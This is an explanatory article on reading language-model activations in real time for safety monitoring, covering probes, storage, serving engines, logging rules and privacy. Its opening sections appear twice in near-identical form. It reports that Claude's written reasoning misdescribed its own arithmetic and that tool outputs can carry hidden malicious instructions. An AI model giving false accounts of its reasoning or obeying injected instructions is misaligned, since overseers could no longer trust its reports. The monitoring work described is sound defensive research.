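# Real-time monitoring of the internal activity of AI systems, and its limits

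## What a running language model computes, and what a monitor can read

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and appending one. For each piece, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which users never see and which the computer normally overwrites within moments. Real-time internal monitoring means reading some of these numbers while the model runs and raising an alarm when they match a known pattern or depart from what is usual. This is useful because the finished text does not always show how the model arrived at it, and because some harms are easier to stop before the text is finished.

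### One sentence through the model

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Llama, a widely used family of models that anyone can download.

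The first step cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Here we treat each of the nine words as one token. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, the list has 4,096 entries. At this stage, the list for "Dallas" is the same in every sentence that contains it.

The nine lists now pass through a stack of *layers*, 32 of them in this model, and each layer has two parts. The first is *attention*, the only place where information moves from one token to another. Attention computes three shorter lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "is" with the key of every token so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. "Dallas" might get 0.5 and "capital" 0.3, with the other tokens sharing the rest (these figures are invented). Attention then adds the values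 together in those proportions to get its result for "is". A layer does this many times in parallel, each time with different learned numbers. Later tokens always get a weight of zero, so they can't change what the model computed at an earlier token.

The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It reads the list after attention has updated it and computes a further change. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds to it:

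*list after a layer = list before it + attention result + feed-forward result*

This running total is the *residual stream*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives from this structure that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. A monitor that reads it at one layer therefore gets the sum of everything the model has added at that token so far, but not the separate contributions. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one added.

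After the last layer, the model uses only the list at the final token, "is". It converts that list into one number for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those numbers into probabilities. The software then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and here it would likely pick "Austin".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, answered a question of this kind. The researchers found internal features that represented Dallas being in Texas, followed by features that connected Texas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was using the intermediate step, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

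### Why activations last only a moment

During *prefill*, a model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, and this phase ends when it produces the first token of the answer. During *decoding*, it produces the rest one token at a time. "Austin" goes through all 32 layers to produce the next token, which then goes through the same layers, and this repeats until the answer is complete. A monitor can therefore check the whole prompt before the user receives any of the answer, but it has to check the answer as the model generates it.

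The server stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache, because every later token needs them and would otherwise require recomputing them. *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the cache's size at about 4 gigabytes for a single request of some 32,000 tokens to Llama 3.1 8B. Many servers also keep the keys and values of prompt openings that recur across requests. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes how the server skips the computation for those tokens when an opening recurs, so that request produces no new residual stream for a monitor to read at those tokens.

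Serving software keeps no such store for the residual stream. Once the next layer has used a token's list, the software no longer needs it. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain that the lists aren't kept by default because memory on graphics processors is scarce. Serving software reuses that memory aggressively, and anything a monitor keeps there leaves less room for the key-value cache and for handling simultaneous requests. Residual-stream data takes up a lot of memory. Our nine-token prompt produces about 1.2 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, at one list per token per layer. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that storing the lists from just four layers of a model of the same width takes 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens.

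Anyone who wants to capture the activations during a run must therefore arrange it in advance. They can copy the numbers out as the model runs, or process them on the spot and keep only the result. *GateWatch* (2026) does the second, computing which of a chosen set of features are active at each selected layer without saving the layer's numbers. If they did neither, they can still use *replay*, which means running the stored text through the same model again. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) obtained its data this way, first generating and saving the texts and then recovering the activations at each position in a fresh pass. Replay works because later tokens never affect the activations at earlier positions, but it yields the activations too late for an alarm to stop anything.

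### Text, logs and activations

The text is the obvious thing to monitor. It consists of the prompt, the answer and, with many current models, written reasoning before the answer. It is the only record a person can read without special tools, and the only direct evidence of what the user received.

Written reasoning is also text, not a record of the computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. In another case, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. I put less weight on the second case because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on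 short prompts, so it could have missed the calculation.

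## What a running language model computes, and what a monitor can read

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in some words, computes which pieces of text are likely to follow, appends one, and repeats. To produce each piece, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which users never see and the computer normally overwrites within moments. Real-time internal monitoring means reading some of these activations while the model runs and raising an alarm when they match a known pattern or depart from what is usual. This is useful because the finished text does not always show how the model arrived at it, and some harms are easier to stop before the text is finished.

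### One sentence through the model

Most current language models share a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in general, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Llama, a widely used family of models that anyone can download.

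The first step cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. We assume nine here, one for each word. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, the list has 4,096 entries. At this stage the list for "Dallas" is the same in every sentence that contains the word.

The nine lists then pass through a stack of *layers* (32 in this model), each with two parts. The first is *attention*, the only place where information moves from one token to another. Attention computes three shorter lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "is" with the key of every token so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. In an invented example, "Dallas" gets 0.5, "capital" gets 0.3, and the other tokens share the rest. Attention then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions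 to produce its result for "is". A layer does this many times in parallel, each time with different learned numbers. Later tokens always get a weight of zero, so they can't change what the model computed at an earlier token.

The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It reads the list after attention has updated it and computes a further change. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds to it:

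*list after a layer = list before it + attention result + feed-forward result*

This running total is the *residual stream*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. A monitor that reads it at one layer therefore gets the sum of everything the model has added at that token so far, but not the separate contributions. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one added.

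After the last layer, the model uses only the list at the final token, "is". It converts that list into one number for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those numbers into probabilities. The software then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. Here it will probably pick "Austin".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, answered a question of this kind. The researchers found internal features that stood for Dallas being in Texas, and then features that connected Texas to Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was using the intermediate step, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

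### Why activations last only a moment

During *prefill*, a model processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the answer. During *decoding*, it produces the rest one at a time. Each new token, starting with "Austin", goes through all 32 layers to produce the next. A monitor can therefore check the whole prompt before the user receives any of the answer, but it has to check the answer as the model produces it.

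The server does keep the keys and values from each step. Computing each new token requires those of all the tokens before it, so the server stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the cache's size at about 4 gigabytes for a single request of some 32,000 tokens to Llama 3.1 8B. Servers can also keep the keys and values of prompt openings that recur across requests. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes how the server then skips the computation for those tokens, so a monitor has no new residual stream to read for them in that request.

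Serving software normally keeps no such store of the residual stream, because a token's list is not needed once the next layer has used it. According to *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), memory on the graphics processors that run these models is scarce and serving software reuses it aggressively, so whatever a monitor keeps leaves less room for the key-value cache and for handling requests at the same time. Even the nine-token prompt produces about 1.2 million residual-stream numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, counting one list per token per layer. For a model of the same width, Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that storing just four layers for a text of 8,000 tokens takes 268 megabytes.

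Anyone who wants the activations while the model runs must therefore arrange for it in advance. They can copy the activations out, or process them on the spot and keep only the result. *GateWatch* (2026) takes the second approach. At each selected layer, it computes which of a chosen set of features are active, and it does not save the layer's activations. Someone who did neither can still use *replay*, which means running the stored text through the same model again. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) first generated and saved its texts, then recovered the activations at each position in a fresh pass. Replay works because later tokens never affect the activations at earlier ones, but it recovers them too late for an alarm to interrupt the answer.

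### Text, logs and activations

The text is the obvious thing to monitor. It consists of the prompt, the answer and, with many current models, written reasoning before the answer. A person can read it without special tools, and it directly shows what the user asked and received.

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one approximating the sum and the other working out its last digit. In another case, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. That second case is weaker evidence because their method could have missed the calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of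 the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Ordinary logs usually store the text too, along with times, token counts, errors, and the calls a model makes to outside tools such as a web search or a file system. According to Yu and colleagues, mainstream serving software provides figures on processor and memory use, records of errors and operations, and traces of a request's path through the system, but little of the model's internal state. Logs can show what happened around the model. For example, if an answer claims that a file is gone, a monitor can't tell from the text or the activations whether the delete command ran, but it can tell from a log of tool calls or a log that shows the command failing with an error.

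Activations can show content that never appears in the output, such as "Texas" in the example above, and can show other content before the model writes it. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the researchers found candidate rhymes for the end of the second line before the model had begun that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" concept made it end the line with "habit" instead. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this kind of early information to monitor an AI agent before it acts. The software reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and estimates how likely the agent's next action is to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.

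Activations come without labels, so nothing in a list of 4,096 numbers marks one of them as being about Texas. Anthropic reports that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, so a monitor that has to keep pace with the model needs a much cruder method.

### A score for every token

The usual crude tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary model that has only three activations. If text about cats produces average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those numbers define a direction, and activations that point the same way suggest that the text is about cats. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

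Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached them to image-recognition models, compared them to thermometers, and ensured that measuring never influenced the model. By 2026, probes were running in commercial services, including Google's Gemini, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports.

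A probe applied to each token in turn produces a *score trace*. Suppose a probe detects requests to destroy data, with scores between 0 and 1, and a user types "Tidy the old folder, delete the backups and report". The values below are invented.

| Position | Token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tidy | 0.06 |
| 2 | the | 0.04 |
| 3 | old | 0.05 |
| 4 | folder | 0.08 |
| 5 | , | 0.05 |
| 6 | delete | 0.14 |
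| 7 | the | 0.11 |
| 8 | backups | 0.92 |
| 9 | and | 0.13 |
| 10 | report | 0.07 |

The score jumps at "backups", where attention can first combine the verb with its object, and drops again at the next token. A short, large rise like this is a *spike* in the score trace. Researchers also use the word for spikes in the activations themselves, which need not occur at the same tokens. Sun and colleagues study cases where a few activations exceed the normal scale by several orders of magnitude, and treat these spikes as a product of the model's architecture and training. A probe for destructive requests may give a token with such a spike an ordinary score.

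A *structured pattern* is a regularity across tokens, layers or activations that chance would rarely produce. An example would be if a probe's output rose at the object of every "delete" in a long task and stayed flat at every "copy". No single value in the pattern has to be large, and size alone is a poor guide to importance. In later research on Claude, Anthropic identified internal patterns, linked to particular words, that the model relied on for silent reasoning, and these were smaller in magnitude than its other representations.

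Is the spike at "backups" real, and would the monitor have caught it if it had been shorter? The same questions apply to every signal that an internal monitor reports.

A rise in the probe's score is real if it reflects the property the probe is supposed to detect. The 0.92 might instead be a response to the word "backups" alone, if most of the destructive requests in the probe's training examples mentioned backups. In that case, "Never delete the backups" would score just as high. Finding out which explanation is right requires testing sentences beyond those in the table, and sometimes experimenting on the model itself.

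A monitor that read only every second token to save computation, starting with the first, would miss the spike. It would record 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.13, none of which would cause alarm. If the spike had lasted two tokens, the monitor would have read one of them. A signal can also be present at only some layers. If one layer adds something to the residual stream and a later layer cancels it, a probe placed after the later layer can't detect it, even if the probe reads every token.

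A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an alarm on a harmless case, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. A *false negative* is a harmful case that passes without an alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. This tradeoff is harder to manage when harmful and harmless cases look alike, as in the field Kramár and colleagues chose, where requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help defending against one.

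How much a false positive rate matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that contain what the monitor is meant to detect. If nearly every user of a service is harmless, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitor wrongly flags only a small fraction of harmless requests.

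## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

An operator who wants to keep part of the residual stream must choose which layers and tokens to read, whether to store the full lists of numbers or only a detector's scores, and how precisely to store each number. The operator must also decide how long to keep the records and who may access them. Storage cost limits all of these choices.

### How much space activations take

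Consider a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. At 16-bit precision, each number takes 2 bytes:

*32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes per token*

| Record | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 262,144 bytes | 262 GB |
| Four layers | 32,768 bytes | 33 GB |
| One layer | 8,192 bytes | 8.2 GB |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 4 MB |

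For four layers and 8,192 tokens, the same sum gives the 268 megabytes that Schmitt-Ulms calculated for a text of roughly 8,000 tokens. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The records for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression, or about 11 kilobytes per token. That is only about a third more than one layer of the example model, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. The size of a record depends on the length of the list and the number of layers, and these grow much more slowly than the parameter count.

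The 262 gigabytes cover only one list per token per layer, but the model also computes queries, keys, values and intermediate results in its feed-forward networks. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares DMI-Lib, the recording tool that Yu and colleagues built, with the built-in recording feature of vLLM, a widely used open serving engine. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, DMI-Lib's fullest setting captured about 13 times as many numbers per token as vLLM did when set to record every layer. At that ratio, a million tokens of the example model would take about 3.4 terabytes.

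Some newer models hold another kind of internal data. In 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, the model keeps a fixed-size block of numbers for each request, called the state, and overwrites it at every token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* puts the state at about 54 megabytes with the model split across eight processors, so saving a copy after every token would take at least 54 terabytes per million tokens. The engineers needed to return to earlier states to undo wrong guesses when the server drafts several tokens ahead. They stored each step's inputs, which take about 1 kilobyte for every 64 kilobytes of state, and recomputed the state from those. A monitor could save space in the same way, but the recomputation has to be exact. An early version used a slightly different formula for one quantity, and the state drifted while every output still looked correct.

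### Layers, tokens and precision

If a probe already exists, the operator needs to record only the layer it reads. Choosing layers is harder when the records are for probes that nobody has built yet, because the most useful layer is unknown and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. A few layers spread through the model are a reasonable compromise. One of Schmitt-Ulms's example commands takes layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 of a 36-layer model.

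The operator also has to record exactly where in a layer the numbers came from. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the documentation for the engine's built-in feature, lists from the final layer come without the normalisation the model applies at its output. A probe trained on normalised lists could give misleading scores on unnormalised ones. Attention weights are often unavailable because fast attention routines such as FlashAttention never write them out as a separate result. A tool can't copy them unless someone changes the routine.

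For tokens, the smallest useful record is often a single list at the last token of the prompt, where attention can gather information from everything before it. According to the project page for *vLLM Hook*, the agent-monitoring software that Ko and colleagues described, reading only this position adds a much smaller delay, which does not grow with the length of the prompt. But the record contains nothing from the answer, and it can miss a brief signal in the prompt. In the earlier example, the score was 0.92 at "backups" but only 0.07 at "report", the last token.

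Compared with storing 2 bytes per number, storing 4 doubles the space the lists need, and storing 1 halves it. Rounding to 1 byte also changes a probe's input, so the operator should test the probe on rounded lists before relying on them.

Recording can also slightly change the model's results. Yu and colleagues compared the outputs of a small Qwen model with and without recording points. At 16-bit precision, reading the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit, but reading queries and keys changed it. The extra copy stopped the software from merging neighbouring calculations, so it had to round an intermediate result. At 32-bit precision, the difference disappeared.

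### Copying activations out of a serving engine

The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), while the programs that store its activations usually run on the ordinary processor (CPU). The simplest method is to pause at each layer, send the activations to the CPU, and continue. This is slow because the GPU is idle during every transfer. The pauses also prevent the engine from using CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that run with very little involvement from the CPU.

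Goodfire and Yu and colleagues both avoid the pauses in much the same way:

1. When the model reaches a recording point, the GPU copies the list into a reserved area of its own memory, and the model carries on.
2. The software adds a short entry to a queue, giving the location of the copy.
3. A separate thread on the CPU picks up the entry and transfers the list while the model works on something else.
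4. Another thread labels the list with its request and token position, then writes it to storage.

Labelling activations is difficult because an inference engine combines tokens from many requests into one batch to keep the GPUs busy, and may split a long prompt across several batches. Goodfire's software has to separate each batch by request and work out where every piece belongs in its original text. A mistake could label one user's activations as part of another user's request.

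Yu and colleagues measured the delay on an Nvidia H100 GPU. With seven recording points per layer, DMI-Lib slowed the processing of stored prompts by 3.6% on average. The standard recording hooks in PyTorch, the library developers use to write most of these models, slowed it by 46.9%. In a test of live serving with Llama 3.1 8B, DMI-Lib raised the time per output token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Reserving 2 gigabytes of GPU memory for the copies also reduced the number of requests Qwen3-14B could process at once from 124 to 116.

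The developers ran these tests of their own tool, and the live tests required every tool to copy lists from all layers. With vLLM Hook, the wait for the first token was then 10 to 15 times longer than normal, even at one request per second. A monitor that reads only the last token of the prompt would copy far less, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform.

The model can also produce activations faster than the link to the CPU can carry them, and a larger buffer only takes longer to fill. Yu and colleagues caused this overload by switching on 325 recording points while the model processed prompts, and the work took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. An operator can either let the model wait or stop recording some requests. In one overloaded test, skipping some requests cut the added time from 692% to 56%. DMI-Lib can skip the newest requests first, which lets it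 finish records it has already begun, or it can give priority to requests that match a rule. The operator should log which requests were skipped, because otherwise they look the same as requests with no notable activity.

A monitor that needs only scores can avoid most of this traffic by running the probe on the GPU and sending out only the scores. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on a server with eight GPUs. At that rate, the example model would send out 3.7 gigabytes per second for all 32 layers, 115 megabytes per second for one layer, or 56 kilobytes per second for one score per token.

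### What the open engines provide

vLLM has had a built-in recording feature since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the engine could already pass internal lists to a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead to speed up generation. The new feature substitutes a dummy draft model that makes no guesses and simply puts the lists into a cache of its own. A separate component, called a connector, then writes them to disk. The cache takes up GPU memory, and the vLLM Hook project page notes that this leaves less room for the ordinary key-value cache.

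vLLM 0.23.0 has no documented option for saving activations from the answer. The newer development documentation adds one that a client can switch on for a single request, but by default the feature still saves only activations from the prompt. Both versions require the operator to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into smaller pieces. Schmitt-Ulms describes the design as compatible with chunked prefill, but an operator should follow the documentation because it states the restriction for a specific release. The feature is intended for training draft models and analysing activations afterwards, so an operator would probably need a custom connector to send activations straight to a detector for live monitoring.

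SGLang, another open engine, has a setting, off by default, that returns residual stream activations. Goodfire modified SGLang's code instead. Its version reads activations only during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, so Goodfire generated the texts first and then ran them through the model as prompts. This works for research on stored text, but not for a monitor that must stop a harmful answer partway through.

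Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine has a debugging feature that can copy out internal lists. In Yu and colleagues' test with Qwen3-4B, TensorRT-LLM took 9.3 milliseconds per output token with this feature on, while vLLM took 4.5 without any recording. Hugging Face's Transformers library can also return the lists, but its simplest method holds them until a whole batch finishes. That method ran out of memory with 64 texts per batch.

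None of this produces activations for a prompt opening that the server has cached and doesn't recompute. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes one remedy, storing the activations next to the keys and values. Any later program that needs them then receives the full set for the opening instead of truncated or wrong activations, but this requires a second, large cache.

### What ordinary logs contain

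OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a program should log each time it calls a language model. The conventions, which are still in development, require the type of operation, the provider's name and, if the call fails, an error type. They recommend token counts, the reason the model stopped, the name of the model that answered, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

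Many services store the text itself, but under the conventions, software should not capture prompts, answers or system instructions unless the operator opts in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in, although the tool's name is a recommended field. A log that follows the defaults could therefore show that an agent called a file-deletion tool without showing which file it tried to delete.

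One of the recommended fields records how many prompt tokens came from a cache. This is useful for internal monitoring because the operator can see how many tokens may have produced no new residual stream.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields available in its conventions. None is for activations, but there are fields for an evaluation's name, numerical score and explanation. An operator could use these to record a probe's overall score for an answer, but would need to store per-token scores elsewhere.

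The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring of the system once it is on the market and in use. For systems that check data against a database, artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists details to log, such as the time of use, the database, the matching data and the people who verified the result.

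These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III of the Act) must now comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems inside products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I) must comply from 2 August 2028.

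Article 12 does not require logs of activations either. It concerns events, and an alarm from an internal monitor could reasonably count as an event that helps to identify a risk, but it is harder to read the article as requiring the thousands of numbers behind the alarm. Critics of current logging propose other additions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, and that logs should also capture failures in delegation, human oversight and the repair of mistakes. An operator who wants activations for an investigation will therefore have to decide to keep them without a standard or law that requires it.

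### Three ways to keep records

Suppose a service uses the example model to handle a million requests a day, each 1,000 tokens long, for a total of a billion tokens a day.

**The operator can keep only the scores.** One probe produces 4 gigabytes of scores a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. With these, an investigator can find the token where a score rose and check whether similar rises happened months earlier. They can also apply a new alarm threshold to old requests and count how many it would have flagged. They cannot run a new probe on the old activations, because a score can't be turned back into the 4,096 numbers that produced it. If the old probe was responding only to the word "backups", an investigator might suspect this from the scores but would need more evidence to test it. The operator should also store the probe's version with each score, since retraining can change what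 a score of 0.9 means.

**One option is to keep the lists of activations briefly and save them permanently only after an alarm.** Holding one layer for 24 hours takes 8.2 terabytes. If the monitor flags one request in a thousand, the permanent archive grows by 8.2 gigabytes a day. Investigators can run new probes on the flagged requests and compare the activations at a spike with those at neighbouring tokens. However, the archive contains only requests that the monitor flagged, so investigators can't use it to find out how many harmful requests the monitor missed. If no alarm sounded when an agent deleted a user's files on Monday, and the user reports it on Thursday, the lists will already be gone.

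**Saving all 32 layers for a random sample** of one request in a thousand takes 262 gigabytes a day, or about 7.9 terabytes for 30 days. The sample shows what ordinary activity looks like at every layer. Researchers can use it to estimate how often a new probe would raise false alarms, and search it for harmful requests that the old monitor missed. But it will contain few rare events. If the service receives ten harmful requests a day, the sample will include one about every hundred days, and an investigator looking for a particular request will almost certainly not find it there.

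Scores take up so little storage that an operator who runs a probe has little reason to discard them for any request. Adding a short buffer and a random sample of one layer would cover much of what the scores can't, and the sample would take only another 8.2 gigabytes a day. If the operator also keeps the text and the exact model version, it can replay requests that are in neither the buffer nor the sample.

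### Privacy

Deleting the text but keeping the activations does not make a record anonymous. Before the first layer, each token's activations are copied from a lookup table, so anyone with the table can recover the text. Later layers mix in context, but someone with the model could still try to recover the text one token at a time. They would run every token in the vocabulary through the model, keep the one whose activations best match those recorded at the first position, and then repeat this for the next position. This is possible in principle because later tokens never change the activations at earlier positions. It would take a lot of computation, and rounding could cause mistakes.

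A probe reveals less than the full text, but it is much easier to use. Someone with access to stored activations could train a probe to detect medical topics and find out which users had asked about their health, even if the service's operator never intended to collect that information.

Each file that vLLM's feature saves contains the text's token numbers alongside the activations, so nobody would need to reconstruct the text from the activations. The files go into the server's temporary directory by default. For live use, vLLM recommends keeping them in memory and having the client delete them soon after creation. By default, the server also ignores file locations that clients supply, since a malicious client could otherwise write files anywhere on the server.

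OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for leaving text out of ordinary logs, including storage cost, regulation, and the need for different rules on who can see operational data and user data. These reasons apply to activations too. For services that handle sensitive text, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. An operator could do the same with activations. Engineers who respond to alarms would see the scores and request numbers, while a smaller group could open the activations themselves. When a user deletes a conversation, the operator would have to delete its activations, including any copies in the alarm archive or the random sample.

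Scores need protection too, because a high score for self-harm next to an account name is sensitive personal information, even though it doesn't reveal the user's exact words.

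## Building a detector for a known pattern

An operator who knows what to look for can train a detector on examples of it. To detect requests to destroy data, for example, the operator collects such requests, records the activations they produce, and works out how these differ from the activations produced by harmless requests. The usual detector is a linear probe, which needs so little computation that it can run at every token.

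### From labelled examples to a probability

The developer might start with a thousand requests to delete, overwrite or wipe data, labelled 1, and a thousand to copy, move or list it, labelled 0. They run every request through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over all tokens.

Besides its weight for each activation, a linear probe has one extra number, the offset, which it adds to the weighted total. Take a model with only three activations, and a probe with weights (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and an offset of −1. One request produces the activations (1.0, 2.0, 0.4) and another produces (3.0, 1.0, 0.4):

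*(0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.2 × 2.0) + (0.5 × 0.4) − 1 = −0.4*

*(0.8 × 3.0) + (−0.2 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.4) − 1 = 1.4*

A standard formula, the logistic function, then turns the score into a probability:

*probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))*

A score of 0 gives 50%, so the first request gets 40% and the second gets 80%. These percentages depend on the mix of training examples. If half of the examples were destructive but destructive requests are rare in real use, the actual chance that a request rated 80% is destructive is much lower than 80%.

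To find the weights, the training software computes a penalty for each example, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If the first request was destructive, the penalty is 0.91. The software then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. One step changes the weights to about (0.86, −0.08, 0.52) and the offset to −0.94, which raises the request's probability from 40% to 49%. The software repeats this over all the examples until the total penalty stops falling, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

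A probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. With only two thousand examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Developers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on texts that were not in its training data.

Harmful examples are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from very few positive examples. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With one to ten positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 or more positives,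 the gain almost disappeared.

They also had a language model write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a subtler property may well need more real examples.

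### Averages, attention and sparse features

A developer can also get the weights by subtracting averages. If the activations average (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) on destructive requests and (0.5, 1.5, 0.4) on harmless ones, the weights are the difference, (1.5, −0.5, 0.0). The third activation gets a weight of zero because its average is the same in both groups. This method is quick and has few settings to get wrong. The developer can also use the weights for steering, which means adding them to the activations, or subtracting them, to change the model's behaviour.

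However, subtraction ignores how much each activation varies within a group. If the first activation swings between −10 and 10 for unrelated reasons, its weight of 1.5 makes those swings outweigh everything else. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a refinement by Marks and Tegmark that corrects for this, but it requires an estimate of how every pair of activations varies together.

An *attention probe* combines scores from all the tokens and learns how much each token should count. One set of weights gives each token a relevance, and another gives it a score. Suppose three tokens have relevances of 0, 0 and 2, and scores of −1, −1 and 2. The probe turns the relevances into shares of about 11%, 11% and 79%, so the combined score is about 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. A plain average of the scores would be 0, or a probability of 50%. Attention probes suit long texts in which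 only a few words matter, but they have twice as many weights to learn and can learn to give high relevance to the wrong tokens.

A third approach starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one with 16,384 features, about 400 of them active at a time, on the open model Gemma 2 9B. They picked the 1,024 features whose averages differed most between spam and other emails, then trained a linear probe on those alone.

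Sparse autoencoders are attractive for monitoring because people can often describe their features in words, so an engineer can see what set off an alarm. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using them because they are expensive to train and may not have a feature that matches the property a monitor needs.

An ordinary linear probe on averaged activations is a sensible first choice when there are few examples. The strongest evidence for this comes from a study that also compared probes with much larger monitors.

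### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained several kinds of probe to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read the 31st of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, and their training data was about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o.

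In their first attempt at generating the texts, GPT-4o kept using the same words to signal high stakes. So they had it first invent pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, varying the language, length, tone and style. They discarded texts with ambiguous stakes and texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by a few telltale words, such as "minor" or "trivial".

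They tested the probes on about 6,500 texts from six existing collections, including medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model calls software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, but a probe could still score well by matching how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

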